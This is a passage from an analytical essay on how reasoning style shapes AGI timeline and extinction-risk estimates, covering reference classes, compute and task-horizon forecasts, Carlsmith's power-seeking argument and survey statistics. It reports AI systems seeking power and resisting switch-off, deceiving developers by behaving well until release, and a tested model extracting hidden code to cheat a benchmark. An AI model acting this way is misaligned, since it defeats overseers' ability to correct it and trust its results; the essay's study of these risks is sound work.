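Davidson combined these versions, allowed a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. His low and high cases run from 1% to 18% for 2036 and from 5% to 35% for 2100. When he also assumed that AGI would not arrive by 2025, his central estimate for 2036 fell to 4.6%. Martin's estimate for 2100 is 60%, well above even Davidson's high case, though for a somewhat different level of AI. Martin must be relying on more than these reference classes, and the obvious candidate is what AI systems can already do, which Davidson deliberately left out.

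The model also tests a common argument for long timelines, that people have tried to build AGI for decades and failed. Someone who initially gave AGI a 1/100 chance of arriving each year should lower that to 1/150 after 50 years of failure and to 1/200 after 100. Because these changes are modest, a very low probability of AGI in the next decade or two requires having expected, before any research began, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years. The failures since 1956 are mostly evidence against the view that AGI was always imminent.

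A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a summary of Davidson's report, objected that no clear-cut first trial exists and called the approach useless. Davidson doesn't claim that research really consists of separate attempts with a fixed chance of success. He also built models in which AGI requires several steps in sequence, and after a few decades their yearly chances came within a factor of two of his simpler model's. This is a fair defense of the mathematics, but the inputs are easier to challenge. For example, someone might start counting trials in 5000 BC because people have always tried to automate their work. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, that cuts the estimate for 2036 from 4.2% to 0.2%. Davidson brings it back to about 3% by giving ancient years less weight, because technology advanced more slowly then. This correction is sensible, but it depends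 on a view about what causes inventions.

### Classes that suggest danger or speed

Davidson's classes concern only dates. For risk, the class most unfavorable to humans is species that died out after people reached their territory. Lohn (2026) mentions in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that this precedent swayed some worried forecasters.

Frequencies can produce high risk estimates as well as low ones. Suppose that half of the large animal species on some continent vanished after humans arrived. A forecaster who puts humanity in the same class as those species will give a 50% chance of extinction once AI surpasses us. Davidson's central first-trial probability gives a 17% chance of arrival by 2100. If she uses that figure and counts arrival as surpassing us, her overall risk is about 8%. If she uses the 51% from the simple rule instead, it is about 26%. Ruth's 20% lies between these two estimates,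 which the forecaster reached without a theory of how AI would behave.

This class gives an unreliable estimate, though. Large animals often took centuries or longer to disappear, so a share that is right in the long run could be far too high for 2100. The share also depends on which animals she counts. Rats and pigeons have done very well alongside people, and if she includes every insect, the losses look small. To decide whether humans would be more like mammoths or rats, she needs to know why the mammoths died and whether the same cause would operate between AI and people. The cases also differ because people design AI and have some chance to test it first, which no animal could do with humans.

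Past jumps in economic growth, such as Hanson's growth shifts, suggest rapid change. Davidson's class of transformative technologies is close to Hanson's, and the estimate it gives depends heavily on the unit of time. If the two transformative events were farming, roughly 10,000 years ago, and industry, counting in calendar years gives about one every 5,000 years. Davidson instead assumes that the chance of such an event in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. Because progress is now so much faster, the upper limit on the annual chance rises to 1/130, which can make a third event look fairly likely within a lifetime instead of remote.

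Past growth shifts do not imply a high risk of extinction. Humanity survived the shifts to farming and industry, although many particular peoples did not. A forecaster who relies on this reference class could expect an enormous change within decades and still think extinction unlikely, much as Hanson did. Relying on it would therefore weaken the link between short timelines and high risk estimates.

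### Classes that suggest slowness or safety

Three other records favor Martin. People have often predicted that new technology would cause disasters that never came, new technologies have usually spread slowly, and AI researchers have a long history of announcing breakthroughs too early.

Predictions of catastrophe are the hardest to count, because nobody has an agreed list. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008, some people feared it would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Suppose Martin collects 20 such scares, all of them false. Laplace's rule then gives the next one a 1 in 22 chance of being true, or 4.5%. To reach his 0.4% this way, he would need about 250 false alarms, all comparable to the fear of AI. If he starts out thinking that only one scare in a hundred is true, he needs about 150. As with Davidson's dates, a very low estimate comes largely from the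 skepticism a person starts with. And for extinction in particular, the record can only contain false alarms, because nobody would survive to record a warning that proved right.

Slow adoption has better support. Lohn reports that skeptics felt sweeping changes tend to be slow, and the internet had less effect on economic growth than many people predicted. This record concerns how long a technology takes to change the world after it exists, so it is weak evidence about when AGI will be feasible. Martin could accept Ruth's date of 2033 for AI that *can* do more than 90% of jobs and still expect decades to pass before it does them. He would then lower his estimate of the risk of any harm that requires AI to run much of the economy. He would have less reason to lower it for harms that require only a few systems, such as an AI helping someone make a biological weapon.

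The history of AI predictions is evidence about dates, but it contains fewer separate failures than it seems to. McCluskey, the superforecaster whose account Alexander quoted, could see how someone who followed AI through the headlines would find 75 years of hype, with success always about 30 years away. Yet a prediction made after 1996 that AGI would arrive within 30 years has not yet failed. The earlier ones all failed because AGI did not arrive, and that fact is already included in the t/(T + t) rule, so lowering the 51% again for each failed prediction counts the same evidence twice.

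Failed predictions show that AI researchers' confidence has been a poor guide, so Martin can reasonably discount a laboratory's announcement that AGI is two years away. But setting the announcement aside only returns him to the estimate he held before hearing it, and a history of exaggeration gives him no reason to go lower.

Most of these classes bear mainly on one of the two estimates. False alarms and lost species concern risk, while failed AI predictions and the years of research since 1956 concern dates. Slow adoption comes closest to affecting both, but only if "timeline" means the date when AI has changed the economy. Reference-class reasoning can give someone both a long timeline and a low risk estimate only if they choose a reassuring class for each question. Those choices may reflect a lasting preference for cases in which little happened. That preference would be a prior against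 strange conclusions, which is different from reference-class reasoning.

### When no class fits

Because the classes give such different answers, some people conclude that none of them applies. They argue that AI that surpasses humans would be new, so past events are no guide to it. Forecasters do much better with events that have a real record. Alexander calculated from centuries of natural plagues that there is about a 20% chance of one killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. In the 2022 tournament, the experts gave 8% and the superforecasters 4%, and he found both reasonable because medicine has improved. Both groups had started from the historical rate and lowered it by a factor of between two and five. For AI, the choice of starting point alone can change the answer a thousandfold.

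Lohn, who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses a die to explain the difficulty. A player has seen three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank. Going by those three sides, she might estimate the chance of rolling a star at one in three. But the chance could be as low as one in six, if none of the unseen sides has a star, or as high as four in six, if they all do. Lohn thinks that AI risk depends mostly on the unknown sides, and that a single probability doesn't show this.

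An estimate of 25% for extinction could then mean two different things. One forecaster might have strong evidence on both sides, with three times as much against extinction as for it. Another might have almost no evidence, with 0.1% of the total pointing toward extinction, 0.3% against it, and the rest unknown. Both would say 25%, but for the second forecaster extinction is also 99.7% plausible, because only 0.3% of the total counts against it.

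Novelty therefore justifies wide uncertainty but doesn't by itself support a high estimate. AI might also cure most diseases or reach a plateau, and a world in which it ended aging would be as unprecedented as one in which it ended humanity. If every unprecedented outcome were given a probability of 50%, the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes would soon add up to more than 100%. To get to 20%, Ruth has to explain why extinction is more likely than the other new things that could happen. She needs either an argument about causes or a reference class such as the lost species.

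Wide uncertainty is also a problem for very low estimates. Suppose Martin is unsure whether the survival record still applies in a world with advanced AI. If it does, the risk by 2100 is 0.025%. If it doesn't, suppose the risk is Ruth's 20%. His overall estimate is the average of the two, weighted by how likely he thinks each case is, so the higher figure dominates unless he gives it almost no weight. At even odds, his estimate would be about 10%. To reach 0.4%, he must be about 98% sure that the record still applies. He may have good reasons for that confidence, but he can't get them from the 300,000-year record itself, because he is unsure whether it still applies.

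## How do first-principles arguments yield dates and risks?

If Ruth thinks AI differs from earlier technologies, she can't base her estimates on their record. She has to work out what would produce AGI, or a catastrophe, and judge how likely those causes are. People who reason this way usually get a date by estimating how much of some resource AGI needs and how fast the supply is growing. They usually get a risk by listing the events that would lead to disaster and multiplying their probabilities.

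### From computing power to a date

Ajeya Cotra built the best-known model of this kind in 2020, while at Open Philanthropy. The model, known as biological anchors, estimates the arrival date of *transformative AI*, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. It treats computing power as the main bottleneck. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, explains that this replaces a vague question with one about a measurable quantity. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation.

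Cotra estimated how large an artificial neural network would have to be to match the human brain, then how many examples it would need to learn from and how much computation that would take. An example might last seconds if feedback is immediate, or years if the system has to carry out a long plan first, so she calculated the total for several lengths. She also tried other anchors, such as all the computation that animal brains performed during evolution. She gave each anchor a weight and reserved 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low.

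The other half of the model is supply. Companies spend more on training each year, the price of computation falls, and researchers find algorithms that get the same result with fewer operations. Multiplying these three trends gives the growth in *effective compute*. If C is the amount available now, R is the amount required and g is the factor by which supply grows each year, the wait in years is

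log(R/C) / log(g)

GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. If transformative AI needs 10^35 FLOP, a trillion times as much, and effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, it would arrive about 22 years later, in 2042. Cotra used a range of possible compute requirements, so her model gives a probability for each year instead of a single date. Scott Alexander reported her results in *Biological Anchors* as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

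The growth rate can matter more than the comparisons with brains and evolution, which critics often attacked. If the requirement in the example were a thousand times higher, the date would be only about five years later. If supply grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold, the wait would fall from 22 years to 12. Alexander compares these two rates in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Cotra expected roughly the lower one, and Epoch AI later estimated the higher one.

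Most of the difference came from algorithms. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because nobody could directly optimize a system that did not yet exist. She said she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Tom Davidson later added the possibility that AI speeds up AI research, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. When another analyst, John Crox, put Epoch AI's growth figures into Davidson's version, he got 2030.

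### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thought that better inputs could not fix the model. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), written mostly as an imaginary dialogue, begins with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the human brain performs about 10^13 operations per second. Moravec predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010 and that strong AI would arrive with them. Supercomputers that fast were available in 2008, but strong AI did not follow.

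Yudkowsky argued that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. People can extend a graph of computing power, but they have no good measure of the knowledge and know almost nothing about how far more of one can make up for less of the other. He illustrated this with a joke law that the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were true, nobody could use it to predict when the world would end without knowing the IQ needed today.

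He also denied that the brain is a useful benchmark for predicting when AGI will arrive. A brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy too differently for the comparison to be useful, and he thought the same was true of computation. Averaging several such comparisons, or putting a wide range around each, would not help if they all measured the wrong thing.

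The 20-watt example is a good reason not to treat Cotra's median as a precise prediction. It is a weaker objection to the use Holden Karnofsky defended in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Someone can doubt that AGI needs as much computation as the anchors suggest and still believe that amount would probably be enough. The anchors then give a date by which AGI is likely, though it could arrive well before then.

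Yudkowsky rejected the model, but this did not lead him to expect AGI later. He was confident that a skilled designer could build a human-level mind with less computation than a brain uses. He also thought that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. He thought people could predict that AGI would eventually arrive, but that predicting the date was almost impossible until perhaps two years beforehand. He and Cotra both reasoned about causes but disagreed about whether such reasoning could produce a date.

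### Extending the task horizon

Newer forecasts often start from what AI systems can do instead of how much computation they use. METR measures this by paying skilled people to complete software tasks and recording how long they take, as it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It then runs an AI model several times on each task and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks take people longer. The model's *50% horizon* is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, and the model itself usually needs far less time.

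In spring 2026 the best model METR had measured had a horizon of at least 16 hours. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 10.4 times as long, or 3.4 doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, it reaches a work-month in about 14 months, or mid-2027. If it doubles every seven months, METR's original estimate, this takes about 24 months, until spring 2028. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's corrected doubling time since 2023 as 129 days, a little over four months, with a range of 104 to 158 days.

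As with compute, Ruth needs an argument about how long a horizon AGI requires before she can get a date from this trend. If she thinks it requires a work-year, about 2,000 hours, the horizon must double seven times, which would happen in the second half of 2028 at the faster pace and in 2030 at the slower one. Alexander reports that the AI Futures team, a group of forecasters, guesses AI could start improving itself in earnest with a horizon between a few weeks and a few months.

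METR warns that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate every job. METR's test tasks are self-contained and easy to score, while most jobs involve other people and knowledge built up over months. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. If AI's horizon for some essential kind of work were a hundred times shorter than for software, AI would be more than six doublings behind on that work, or over two years at the faster pace.

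The starting point is uncertain too. METR cautions that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR needs tasks a model can't do to find that model's limit, and that Claude Opus 4.6 could already do some of the hardest. METR put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66. At a four-month doubling time, going from 5 hours to 66 takes about 15 months, so the uncertainty about what one model could do in February 2026 is as large as the whole 14-month forecast.

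Later measurements have not removed the difficulty. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that its horizon depended heavily on how the testers treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

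The assumption of a steady pace could be wrong in either direction. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR investigated Anthropic's internal research and found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, which is the feedback that Ruth's argument predicts. But *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI can handle only much shorter tasks in real research than on benchmarks. The length of tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations had predicted. Both findings could be right if AI is improving faster on tidy tasks than on messy ones.

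### From capable systems to loss of control

The main argument for a high risk starts from the idea that power helps with almost any goal. An AI system with the goal of raising a company's profits could do so more easily with more money, more computers and nobody able to switch it off. Even without hating people, a system that is more capable than they are and has different goals from the ones they intended has a reason to take control and keep them from taking it back. Unlike contamination from a nuclear accident, such a system could work against the people trying to fix the problem.

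In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joe Carlsmith broke this argument into six claims about what will happen by 2070. He estimated the probability of each on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true:

1. People will be able to build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems will also make plans and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans (65%).
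2. There will be strong incentives to build such systems (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
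6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. Apart from how hard safe systems are to build in absolute terms, the two lowest reflect Carlsmith's belief that people would notice trouble and respond. He expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems, unless a system was actively deceiving its developers. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) explicitly includes a condition for such deception in its version of the argument, which is that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. A system with that knowledge could behave well until its developers released it. Carlsmith also thought that $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, was still far from the loss of all human power.

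In May 2022, about a year after he published these numbers, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He had warned that the estimate was unstable, and when he tried low and high values for all the claims, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. Moderate disagreement about each of the six claims is enough to produce this forty-fold difference, since an average probability of 46% per claim gives about 1% and an average of 86% gives about 40%.

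The first claim is itself a timeline. If Carlsmith had been 95% sure that such systems would be possible by 2070, instead of 65%, his original estimate would have risen from about 5% to 7.5%. An early arrival could also raise the probabilities of the later claims by leaving less time to prepare. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's investigation of Anthropic, bases both its timeline and its warning on one extrapolation. It extends the recent acceleration to suggest that AI may be less than a year from fully improving itself, and warns that progress at that speed would be "likely to cause everyone to die".

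### Default success and default failure

Carlsmith's argument makes catastrophe depend on a series of steps. If six steps must all occur, and each has a 60% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the probability of catastrophe is 0.6^6, or about 5%. If humanity instead survives only when six safeguards all work, and each has an 80% chance of working if the earlier ones have, the probability of survival is 0.8^6, or about 26%. That leaves a 74% chance of catastrophe, even though each safeguard is likely to work.

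*Default-success* reasoning assumes that things will turn out well unless a particular chain of events leads to disaster, whereas *default-failure* reasoning assumes disaster unless people meet a list of conditions. A related distinction is between conjunctive models, in which several conditions must all hold to cause a catastrophe, and disjunctive models, in which any one of several conditions is enough. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives Carlsmith's argument as an example of a conjunctive model and the AI safety researcher Nate Soares's as a disjunctive one. The six safeguards form a disjunctive model because the failure of any one causes the catastrophe.

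The two ways of counting would agree if people used them consistently, because the chance of disaster and the chance of no disaster must add up to 100%. They give different estimates when forecasters leave things off their lists. A default-success forecaster who has thought of only one route to disaster leaves out the risk from all the others. A default-failure forecaster may treat a safeguard as essential because they overlooked another that could take its place.

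Carlsmith gives reasons for both defaults. People have often pulled back from dangerous technologies. Nuclear accidents led some countries to build fewer reactors, and most countries have avoided human cloning for ethical reasons. If people respond to AI accidents in the same way, disaster would require them to fail repeatedly to correct course. But many organizations may build powerful AI, and some will be less careful than others. If 20 developers each have an independent 97% chance of keeping control of their systems, the chance that all of them succeed is only 54%. Whether this matters depends on whether one escaped system could do irreparable harm or the other 19 could contain it.

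First-principles reasoning doesn't determine which default to use. Martin assumes success by default because people have survived so far, which is reference-class reasoning. Ruth might assume the same until she finds a mechanism that leads to disaster, or she might start from the claim that nobody knows how to control a more capable agent and ask what would save us. Carlsmith had a doubt like Martin's. His whole picture felt to him like one very specific way the future could go, and he thought such pictures usually turn out to be wrong. He tried to reflect this in his probabilities, so even his 5% did not come from first-principles reasoning alone.

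### The dispute over multiplying many stages

Yudkowsky calls one misuse of this method the "multiple stage fallacy". A person lists many stages, gives each a moderate probability and gets a tiny product, whatever the subject. People hesitate to give a stage 97% because it sounds overconfident, so each added stage tends to lower the product. Six stages at 60% each give a 5% chance of catastrophe, while 12 give 0.2%. If the 12 stages only describe the original six in more detail, the risk should still be 5%, and the stages should average about 77%.

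The stages may also have a common cause. Suppose there is a 50% chance that controlling advanced AI is very hard. Each of the six steps to disaster has a 90% chance of happening if control is hard and a 30% chance if it is easy. Each step then has a 60% chance overall, and multiplying the six overall chances gives 5%. But the correct probability of disaster is the average of 0.9^6 and 0.3^6, which is 27%. Multiplication still works if the forecaster updates each step's probability on the earlier steps having happened. Once the first step has happened, control is probably hard, so the second has a 75% chance, the third 84%, and so on. Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional in this way, but he acknowledged that people find it difficult to fully imagine that the earlier steps have occurred.

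A common cause also affects default-failure estimates, but there it lowers the risk. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the world handles AI competently. Every safeguard works if it does, and otherwise each has an independent 60% chance of working. Each safeguard still has an 80% chance of working overall, but the chance that all six work is now 52%, twice the earlier figure. Forecasters who ignore such connections will tend to overestimate the probability of whichever outcome they treat as the default.

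Carlsmith also warned that a conclusion can be true even if some of its premises are false. For example, AI might seize power even without strong incentives to build it, because someone built it out of curiosity. He added a percentage point or two for routes that his six claims missed. But he pointed out that using fewer stages is also risky, because some events really do require many conditions to hold, and a single broad claim can hide them.

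One way to check an estimate is to divide the same question differently. Carlsmith rewrote his argument with three claims instead of six, and again as a list of ways to avoid catastrophe. The answer stayed at about 5%, but he had deliberately kept his numbers consistent and didn't think the exercise removed much bias. A better test would be to give each version to different people and compare their overall estimates. If the estimates differed, part of what looks like disagreement about AI would come from the question's wording.

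### A late date from the same method

Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, a research engineer at OpenAI, used the method to argue against early dates in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). They multiplied ten probabilities to estimate the chance that AI able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less would be in large-scale use by 2043, and got 0.4%.

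Five of the probabilities concern technology. Researchers must invent the algorithms (60%) and a way for AI to learn faster than people do (40%). The cost of running an AI worker must fall below $25 an hour (16%), companies must produce good, cheap robots (60%), and they must build enough chips and power plants (46%). These five multiply to 1.1%. The other five are the chances of avoiding long delays from regulation (70%), from AI itself (90%), from war (70%), from pandemics (90%) and from economic depression (95%). These multiply to 38%. Even without any of these delays, the overall chance would be only about 1%.

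Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's lowest figure, 16%, rests on a comparison with the human brain, as does Cotra's model. They estimated that computers were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains and would improve by at most a factor of 100 within 15 years. They were very unsure how much computation AGI would need, and the 16% mostly represents the chance that it would need much less than a brain uses. The two forecasts start from the same biological fact and reach very different dates, although they are also for different levels of AI.

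The two men admitted that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a low answer. The probabilities would have to average 79% to give a result of 10%, and 93% to give 50%. They defended the method by saying that they had kept the steps general enough to cover many routes to AGI and had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps. For instance, they assumed that in a world close to AGI, people would build chip factories much faster than they do today, but the danger of war would also be greater.

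This answers the objection that the multiplication is crude, but their result still depends on how much they think early AGI would help with the remaining steps. If expensive AGI arrived first, it might help design cheaper chips, better robots and faster ways to build factories, which would raise several of their probabilities at once. They considered this but expected little help, because chips are already close to physical limits on energy use. Someone who expects AI to speed up research could accept most of their framework and reach a much higher probability.

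Readers can also infer little about risk from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's conclusion about dates. The two thought AGI was likely eventually and agreed that it could threaten humanity's existence. They noted that the price of AI labor is irrelevant to a catastrophe that needs to happen only once, such as an attack with an engineered virus. Someone could therefore accept their 0.4% estimate and still think a catastrophe before 2043 was much more likely than that.

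## What would show that style causes both estimates?

People who use the same style can reach different estimates, but style could still push most people's estimates in the same direction. A correlation between timelines and risk estimates isn't enough to show this, because a direct effect of one estimate on the other, a single belief about AI, or selection could also produce it. To distinguish these four explanations, researchers need to test how the correlation responds when they hold a possible cause fixed or change it.

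### Four causal diagrams

In a causal diagram, an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first would change the second if everything else stayed the same.

The common-cause diagram has arrows from reasoning style to the timeline and to the risk estimate, but none between the two estimates. Among people with the same style, timelines should therefore not help predict risk estimates. If a disappointing new model led Ruth to move her date from 2033 to 2045 without changing how she reasons, her 20% risk estimate should stay the same.

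If the timeline's direct effect on the risk estimate is enough to explain how the two are related, Ruth's risk estimate should fall when she moves her date later, and people who share a date should give similar risk estimates however they reason.

If a single belief about AI causes both estimates, the estimates should be uncorrelated among people who agree on that belief, and how those people reason about medicine or bridges shouldn't predict either estimate. But if reasoning style also shapes the belief, a researcher who compares only people who agree on it will miss the effect style has through the belief, and may wrongly conclude that style had no effect.

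If selection explains the correlation, both estimates affect whether someone joins the AI safety community. A sample that mixes members with outsiders can then show a correlation between the estimates, but among members alone it could be slightly reversed. If either short timelines or a high risk estimate is enough to make someone join, members with long timelines will mostly be people who think the risk is high.

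### How an early date could raise the risk

The sooner superintelligent AI arrives, the less time there is for alignment research. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, Stephen McAleese guessed that superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He assumed that each further year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point, so that researchers would solve the problem in roughly 50 years. By his figures, the risk would be 39% if the AI arrived in 2033 and almost zero if it arrived in 2080. Two people could agree on the risk for any given arrival year and still give very different overall estimates because they expect different dates.

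Martin's 0.4% is hard to reach this way, because he can't be certain that superintelligence will arrive in 2080. If he gave a 10% chance to it arriving in 2045, when the risk is 27% by McAleese's figures, that alone would add 2.7 percentage points. So he must also think the risk at any given date is lower than McAleese's figures imply.

McAleese called his figures very uncertain, and his straight line combines opposing effects. More people may take up alignment research, but they will probably solve the easiest problems first. Their work also becomes more relevant as they learn what kind of system they have to make safe. If most of the useful work can happen only in the last few years before arrival, a later date adds less safety than the line implies, because those years come either way. Waiting may even add danger, because as computers get cheaper, more organizations can afford to build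 such a system, including some too small to pay for a safety team.

The speed of *takeoff*, the passage from roughly human ability to something far beyond it, also matters. Heninger (2022), in *Against a General Factor of Doom*, notes that the AI researcher Paul Christiano seems to expect short timelines to come with a slower takeoff. For someone with that view, an early date means less time to prepare but more time to react once the change begins. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of that piece disagreed, arguing that early dates and fast takeoffs go together and both raise the risk, and that people's answers on all three should correlate heavily. The direct effect of timeline estimates on risk estimates may therefore be strong for some forecasters and weak for others.

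### Holding style fixed

Researchers can't make everyone reason alike, but they can estimate what the correlation would be if everyone did. Let T be a person's timeline, scored so that higher means earlier, R their risk estimate and S their reasoning style, scored so that higher means more reliance on first principles. Write r_TR for the correlation between timeline and risk, and so on. The *partial correlation* between timeline and risk with style held fixed is

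r_TR·S = (r_TR − r_TS × r_RS) / √((1 − r_TS²)(1 − r_RS²))

Suppose style correlates 0.6 with early timelines and 0.6 with high risk estimates, and the two estimates correlate 0.4 with each other. If style were the only source of the correlation between the estimates, that correlation would be 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. Controlling for style leaves a partial correlation of (0.4 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.6²), or about 0.06, so style would account for nearly all of the correlation, as the strong form of the hypothesis requires. If style correlated only 0.3 with each estimate, the partial correlation would be about 0.34, which is consistent with only the weak form.

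Researchers can also use the formula to hold the timeline fixed. With the first set of numbers, style and risk estimates still correlate at about 0.49 among people who give the same date. If style affected risk estimates only by shortening timelines, that correlation would be zero.

### What a poor questionnaire hides

These calculations assume that the researcher knows each person's style exactly, but scores on a real questionnaire also reflect moods, misreadings and guesses. The *reliability* of the questionnaire is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. Random error multiplies a correlation by the square root of the reliability, so with a reliability of 0.5, the two correlations of 0.6 appear as about 0.42. The formula then gives (0.4 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18), or about 0.27. Style still accounts for nearly all of the link, but two thirds of it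 appears to remain after controlling for style, so the researcher looks for the explanation elsewhere.

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, show the same problem with simulated data for 120 summer days. Hot weather raised both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, so the two correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33. In 10,000 runs of the simulation, controlling for the ratings left a spurious but statistically significant correlation 92% of the time.

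A bigger survey makes this worse, because the researcher becomes more confident in the same mistake. In one set of Westfall and Yarkoni's calculations, with a reliability of 0.4, the chance of a false finding was 20% with 120 people and 76% with 30,000, even though the underlying correlations were weaker in the larger sample. They also concluded that moderately reliable measures cause the most errors, and very unreliable ones fewer. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* disputes this, using a derivation in which the reliabilities of the two measures can differ. At least in the example here, a worse measure of style always leaves more of the correlation unexplained, up to the full 0.4.

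Researchers who know the reliability can correct for it. Dividing 0.42 by the square root of 0.5 gives back 0.6, and structural equation models, which estimate a trait and the error in measuring it together, do this more generally. Without a correction, comparing style with beliefs about AI is unfair if the beliefs are measured more reliably. A direct question about whether AI will soon automate AI research may get quite reliable answers. If researchers measure style with a few vague questions, the belief will seem to explain more, even if style explains just as much.

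### When two groups look like a correlation

Much of the available evidence compares AI specialists with generalists. Suppose a researcher asks four people from each group for two estimates and gets these answers, which are invented:

| Forecaster | Group | Date for AGI | Extinction risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI safety | 2030 | 20% |
| 2 | AI safety | 2030 | 30% |
| 3 | AI safety | 2040 | 20% |
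| 4 | AI safety | 2040 | 30% |
| 5 | Generalist | 2070 | 1% |
| 6 | Generalist | 2070 | 3% |
| 7 | Generalist | 2080 | 1% |
| 8 | Generalist | 2080 | 3% |

Across all eight people, earlier dates correlate with higher risk estimates at 0.93. Within each group the correlation is zero, because the same two risk estimates appear with both the earlier and the later date.

Now suppose the four safety researchers all reason from first principles and the four generalists all reason from reference classes. Holding style fixed reduces the correlation between the two estimates from 0.93 to zero, as it would if style caused both. But holding fixed anything else that divides the groups in the same way, such as their employers or their friends, does the same, so this result can't show that style is the cause, even with a thousand more people in each group.

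Real groups differ in many such ways. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts but only 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quoted these figures from the institute's report. Another reader pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. This reader suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and suggested giving everyone a standard personality test.

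A zero correlation within each group doesn't rule out style as a cause either, because if everyone in a group reasons alike, style can't produce differences within it. The informative cases are people who reason differently from most of their group, such as safety researchers who rely on base rates and generalists who rely on mechanisms.

### Existing measures of how people think

Psychologists already have tests that look suitable for measuring reasoning style. *Actively open-minded thinking* is a willingness to consider other opinions, take contrary evidence seriously and delay reaching a conclusion. Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, recommend a 13-item scale on which people rate statements such as “Changing your mind is a sign of weakness.” The *cognitive reflection test* consists of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one version,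 from *Analytic Thinking and Political Orientation in the Corona Crisis*, a postcard and a pen cost 150 cents together, and the postcard costs 100 cents more than the pen. The tempting answer is that the pen costs 50 cents, but it costs 25.

Ruth and Martin could both get top marks on both tests. A person can be eager to hear contrary evidence and quick to catch a wrong answer without preferring either mechanisms or frequencies. The nearest link is that people who score high on open-minded thinking do better on tasks where they should use a base rate. But those tasks have correct answers, and neglecting the base rate is a mistake. Ruth thinks that the available reference classes don't fit AI. She may be wrong, but she isn't making that mistake. Stanovich and Toplak also report that high scorers are no less biased toward their own side than other people. That is surprising for a scale of open-mindedness,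 and it is a real drawback in studying a dispute with two camps.

Reliability also varies. Stanovich and Toplak report 0.84 for their scale, but *Susceptibility to poor arguments* reports 0.66 for a shorter scale of open-minded thinking and 0.57 for a cognitive reflection test. *The role of actively open-minded thinking* reports 0.70 for Americans and 0.62 for the Swiss. With a reliability of 0.66, the correlation left in the worked example would be 0.21 instead of 0.06. Reliability is only how consistently a scale's items measure something, which may not be reasoning style. If open-mindedness scores correlated just 0.3 with reasoning style, and had no other connection to the two estimates, holding the scores fixed would only reduce the correlation between the estimates from 0.4 to 0.38.

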